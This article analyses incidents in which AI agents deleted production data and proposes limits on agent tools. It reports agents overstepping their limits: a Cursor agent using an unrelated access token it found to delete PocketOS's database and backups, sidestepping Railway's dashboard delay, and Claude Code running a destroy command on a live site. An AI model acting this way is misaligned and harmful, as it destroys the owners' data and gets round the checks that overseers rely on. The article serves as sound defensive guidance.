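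In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud when the agent deleted a different site, a course platform with two and a half years of students' work. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks from a written description and keeps a list of what exists. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he used one set-up for both to save $5 to $10 a month.

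The loss came about in five steps:

1. Grigorev had left Terraform's list on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing systems as missing and began to create them again.
2. He noticed that it was creating far too much and cancelled the command, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old list to the new computer so that the agent could compare them.
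4. The agent replaced the current list with the old one, which described the live course platform.
5. The agent proposed Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev let it run, and it deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data about 24 hours after the deletion. He had been at the keyboard, had already interrupted the agent once, and had read its proposal before the last command ran. That command used an auto-approve option, so Terraform didn't ask for confirmation.

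In April 2026, the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups stored in the same volume. The agent's instructions contained a rule against unrequested destructive commands, but as the agent quoted it, the rule covered only the version-control program git.

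Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the company didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, while requests from programs took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee confirmed in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the delay applied only to the dashboard. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data and extended the delay to requests from programs, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

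Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

In the fourth case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files from online copies in Dropbox.

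### Which limits would have helped

The table gives a judgement, based on these accounts, of what each limit would probably have done. Nobody has rerun the incidents with the limits in place.

| Limit | Replit | DataTalks.Club (Grigorev) | PocketOS | Lecture notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower turn limit | Only by luck | Only by luck | Only by luck | Only by luck |
| No write access outside the task | Prevented | Prevented, with separate accounts | Prevented | Prevented |
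| Approval that names what will be deleted | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | Probably prevented, if Railway enforced it | Probably prevented |
| Cap on records or objects per call | Prevented, if it covered whole tables | Prevented | No effect, because the agent deleted one volume | Might have reduced the loss |
| Delayed deletion, backups included | Easier recovery | Much faster recovery | Much faster recovery | Easier recovery |
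| Access that expires after each job | No effect | No effect | Probably prevented | No effect |

Two of these limits, restricted write access and an approval request that names what will be deleted, would probably have prevented all four losses. Restricting access is safer because it doesn't depend on somebody reading a request carefully. Replit restricted its agent's access after the incident. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. But when the owner publishes a new version, Replit also copies the agent's structural changes from the test database to the live one. If the agent removed a column from the test database, publishing would remove it from the live one too. Replit flags such changes and waits for the owner's approval, so the protection then depends on the owner reading the warning.

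### Why a turn limit can't make a deletion safe

As the invented example of 1,000 runs showed, a lower turn limit gives an agent fewer chances to do harm but also means it completes fewer jobs. Any destructive call the agent still makes does as much damage as before.

A limit on the action directly restricts the damage. If an agent can make five refunds of at most $100 each, the direct loss can't exceed $500, however many turns the run takes. This holds only if software outside the model counts the refunds and the agent has no other way to send money. The $500 excludes indirect losses, such as the time staff spend correcting the accounts.

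Turn limits still help control cost, but an operator who gives an agent a refund tool and sets only a turn limit doesn't know the most the agent could pay out in refunds.

### Limits on what tools can do

#### Reading and writing

An agent investigating a problem may need to read hundreds of records and change only one. A single limit of 50 calls would stop much of that reading while still allowing 50 deletions. Separate limits, such as 200 reads and five writes, would suit this work better.

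But reading can also lead to harm. The agent at PocketOS could delete the volume only because it had read a file containing a token. An operator should keep passwords and tokens out of the files an agent can open, and have a separate program add them to approved requests.

#### Records and value

Software can check the size of a database change before making it final. For a deletion, it opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards as a whole, and runs the command inside it. If the command deletes 12,000 rows and the limit is 20, the software discards the transaction and the rows are still there.

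A limit on the number of objects removed can fail when one object contains many others. A limit of 20 objects would have allowed the PocketOS request, which named a single volume. The software should therefore refuse any command that removes a whole table, volume or account, even if it removes only one. Some databases also can't roll back such commands inside a transaction.

A value limit needs to cap the running total as well as the amount per call. Otherwise, an agent that can't refund $1,000 at once could make ten refunds of $100.

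#### Speed

A rate limit slows an agent down enough for somebody to notice a mistake. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions another case, in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, it would have deleted about 17 in that time. But if nobody noticed, it could still delete 4,800 files in eight hours, so an unattended agent also needs a limit on total deletions.

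#### Approval of irreversible calls

An approval should cover one exact action on one named target and expire soon afterwards. If the agent changes the target, it has to ask again. Crane suggests confirming deletions through a separate channel, such as a text message or email. That works only if the agent can't read the messages and confirm the deletion itself.

The security company Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports and found 344 that concerned companies, 65 of which involved real damage from deleted data. It estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report. That estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that people would refuse the dangerous requests, and only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.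 Grigorev also let the destroy command run after reading the agent's reason for it.

People are more likely to notice a mistake when an approval request names the consequences. "Run terraform destroy?" could refer to a few duplicates, but "Delete the live course database, including 1.9 million answers and all backups?" would probably have stopped Grigorev. The software should take those details from the system that holds the data, because the agent's description may repeat the mistake in its plan.

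#### Totals across agents

As in batch work, a limit on each run doesn't cap the total across runs. If a company has 200 runs a day and each can refund $500, refunds could reach $100,000 a day.

All agents and subagents should therefore draw on one shared allowance, say $2,000 in refunds a day. The software has to reserve the money for each refund before sending it, as with the batch budget described earlier.

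#### Expiry of access

An agent's access should end when its task is finished. Crane's token still worked when the agent found it, long after it was needed. If it had expired an hour after he last managed a domain, Railway would have refused the agent's request. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, and the user chooses which projects each token can access.

Expiry doesn't restrict an agent that makes a mistake while its access is valid. Grigorev's agent was using its access for the job he had given it.

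### Official guidance

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; announced by CISA, 2026). The agencies list the controls discussed here as "recommended best practices" and do not require any of them. They describe the document as general material, not legal advice. Laws or a company's contracts may still make some of the controls compulsory.

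The agencies' strongest advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. But choosing a low-risk task isn't enough on its own. PocketOS had given its agent a routine job in a test environment, and the danger came from a token unrelated to that job.

The agencies also recommend most of the limits described above:

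- **Approval:** A person approves high-impact actions before they happen, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent does not.
- **Access:** Agents get the least access their task needs, with credentials issued only when needed for high-impact actions. Separate roles handle reading and acting.
- **Resource use:** Rate limits interrupt long-running tasks.
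- **Failure:** The agent stops and passes uncertain cases to a person, and operators can return the system to an earlier version.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But if the agents all use the same model and read the same outdated Terraform list, they could all approve the same wrong deletion. A simple program that blocks the deletion of anything marked as live would be less likely to make that mistake.

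The agencies don't recommend specific limits on turns, records or dollars. An operator could follow all of their advice and still set a refund limit of $100 or $100,000, so the operator has to base the limit on what the organisation can afford to lose.

### Stopping partway through a change

Tight limits can also cause damage. An agent that reaches its limit after moving half of a company's customer records may leave the system worse than before. Grigorev had a similar problem when he cancelled the first Terraform command. He was right to cancel it, but doing so left duplicates, and the attempt to clean them up ended in the deletion.

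#### Previews

The software can avoid many of these stops by working out the size of a change before starting it. If a change needs 12 writes and the agent has eight left, the software should refuse the whole change or ask a person for a larger allowance, since stopping after the eighth write would be the worst option.

Several products already offer previews. Railway's staged changes let a user see and discard individual modifications before any take effect, and Replit lets an owner test a new version on a temporary copy of the live system. Terraform can list everything a command would delete. Grigorev noticed the first problem from a long list of resources, which suggests that a list shown before the destroy command might have revealed that problem too.

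The preview has to match what the software does. If somebody approves deleting three duplicate servers and the agent replaces Terraform's list before the deletion runs, the approval shouldn't count. The software can store the approved plan and block it if anything relevant has changed.

#### Reversible steps

A large change is safer to interrupt if the old version stays in use until the new one is ready. To move 10,000 customer records, an agent could do the following:

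1. Copy the records to a new table.
2. Compare the two tables and correct any differences.
3. Switch the application to the new table.
4. Delete the old table a week later, after a person approves it.

If the agent reaches a limit during the first two steps, customers keep using the old table. If it stops after the switch, the old table is still available. The software has to copy over any orders that arrive during the move, or it would lose them at the switch.

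Some actions can't be undone. A company can't recall an email that a customer has read, and it may not recover a refund it has sent. An agent should leave such actions until the end of the job, and the software can hold them for a few minutes so that a person can cancel them.

#### A reserve for recovery

An agent that uses all its allowed writes to make a change has none left to undo it. Suppose the limit is 20 writes, and each step takes one write to make and one to undo. After ten steps, the agent has just enough writes left to reverse everything. A change with more than ten steps needs a higher limit or a point partway through where the agent can safely stop.

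A simpler approach is to keep a separate reserve that the agent can't use for new work. The software saves the old value before each change and uses the reserve only to restore those values. An ordinary program can do this without the model, so recovery still works when the agent has run out of turns or tokens.

This restriction matters because agents can do damage while trying to repair something. The agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were both attempting repairs when they deleted the data. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse. An unrestricted recovery budget would give it more chances to do further damage.

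If undoing individual steps fails, the operator needs a backup that the agent can't delete. In both cases, the command that removed the database also removed the ordinary backups. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform, and every night a program restores one and runs a simple query on it. This tests whether the copy is usable, but a single query won't detect every missing record.

### A default for high-risk tools

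The settings below are for a hypothetical customer-service agent that can read orders, make refunds and correct customer records. They follow from the incidents and arithmetic above, but no experiment has tested these settings together, and a company with larger orders would choose different amounts.

| Control | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 200 per run | The agent asks a person |
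| Writes, including refunds | 5 per run, one at a time | The software starts no further changes |
| Value | $100 per refund | A person decides |
| Records | 20 per write | The software shows a preview and a person decides |
| Irreversible calls | None without approval of the exact action | The call waits, and the request expires after an hour |
| All agents together | $2,000 in refunds and 400 records a day | Changes stop until a named person allows more |
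| Deletions | Take effect after seven days | A person can cancel them until then |
| Access | Ends with the run, or after an hour | The agent needs new access |
| Recovery | 5 writes, only to restore saved values | A person takes over |

With these settings, one run can refund at most $500 or change at most 100 records without approval. A fault that affects every run could cost $2,000 in a day. The operator should choose these totals first, based on the losses the business could absorb, and then use them to set the limits for each run and call.

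The tool or the service behind it has to enforce the limits, and the agent shouldn't have any credential that lets it bypass them. The PocketOS agent avoided the safeguards in Railway's dashboard by sending its request directly. A check in the agent's own toolkit that looks only for familiar deletion commands could miss a similar request.

The same limits suit attended and unattended work, but approvals take longer at night. A one-hour expiry would cancel requests before anyone saw them, so an unattended agent should save its proposed changes in a list for review in the morning. The software would recheck each change before running it, because the order may have changed overnight. The agent also needs the ordinary limits on turns, time and model fees, since none of the settings above would stop it from reading the same order 200 times.

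The agencies recommend giving agents more independence in stages. A new agent could start by proposing changes for a person to make. If a careful reviewer checks 300 proposed refunds and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%, by the same calculation as for false stops. For refunds of at most $100, the expected loss would be up to $1 each, and the company could reasonably stop reviewing them individually. The same record wouldn't justify letting the agent permanently close accounts without approval. At a 1% error rate, about 50 of every 5,000 closures would be mistakes.
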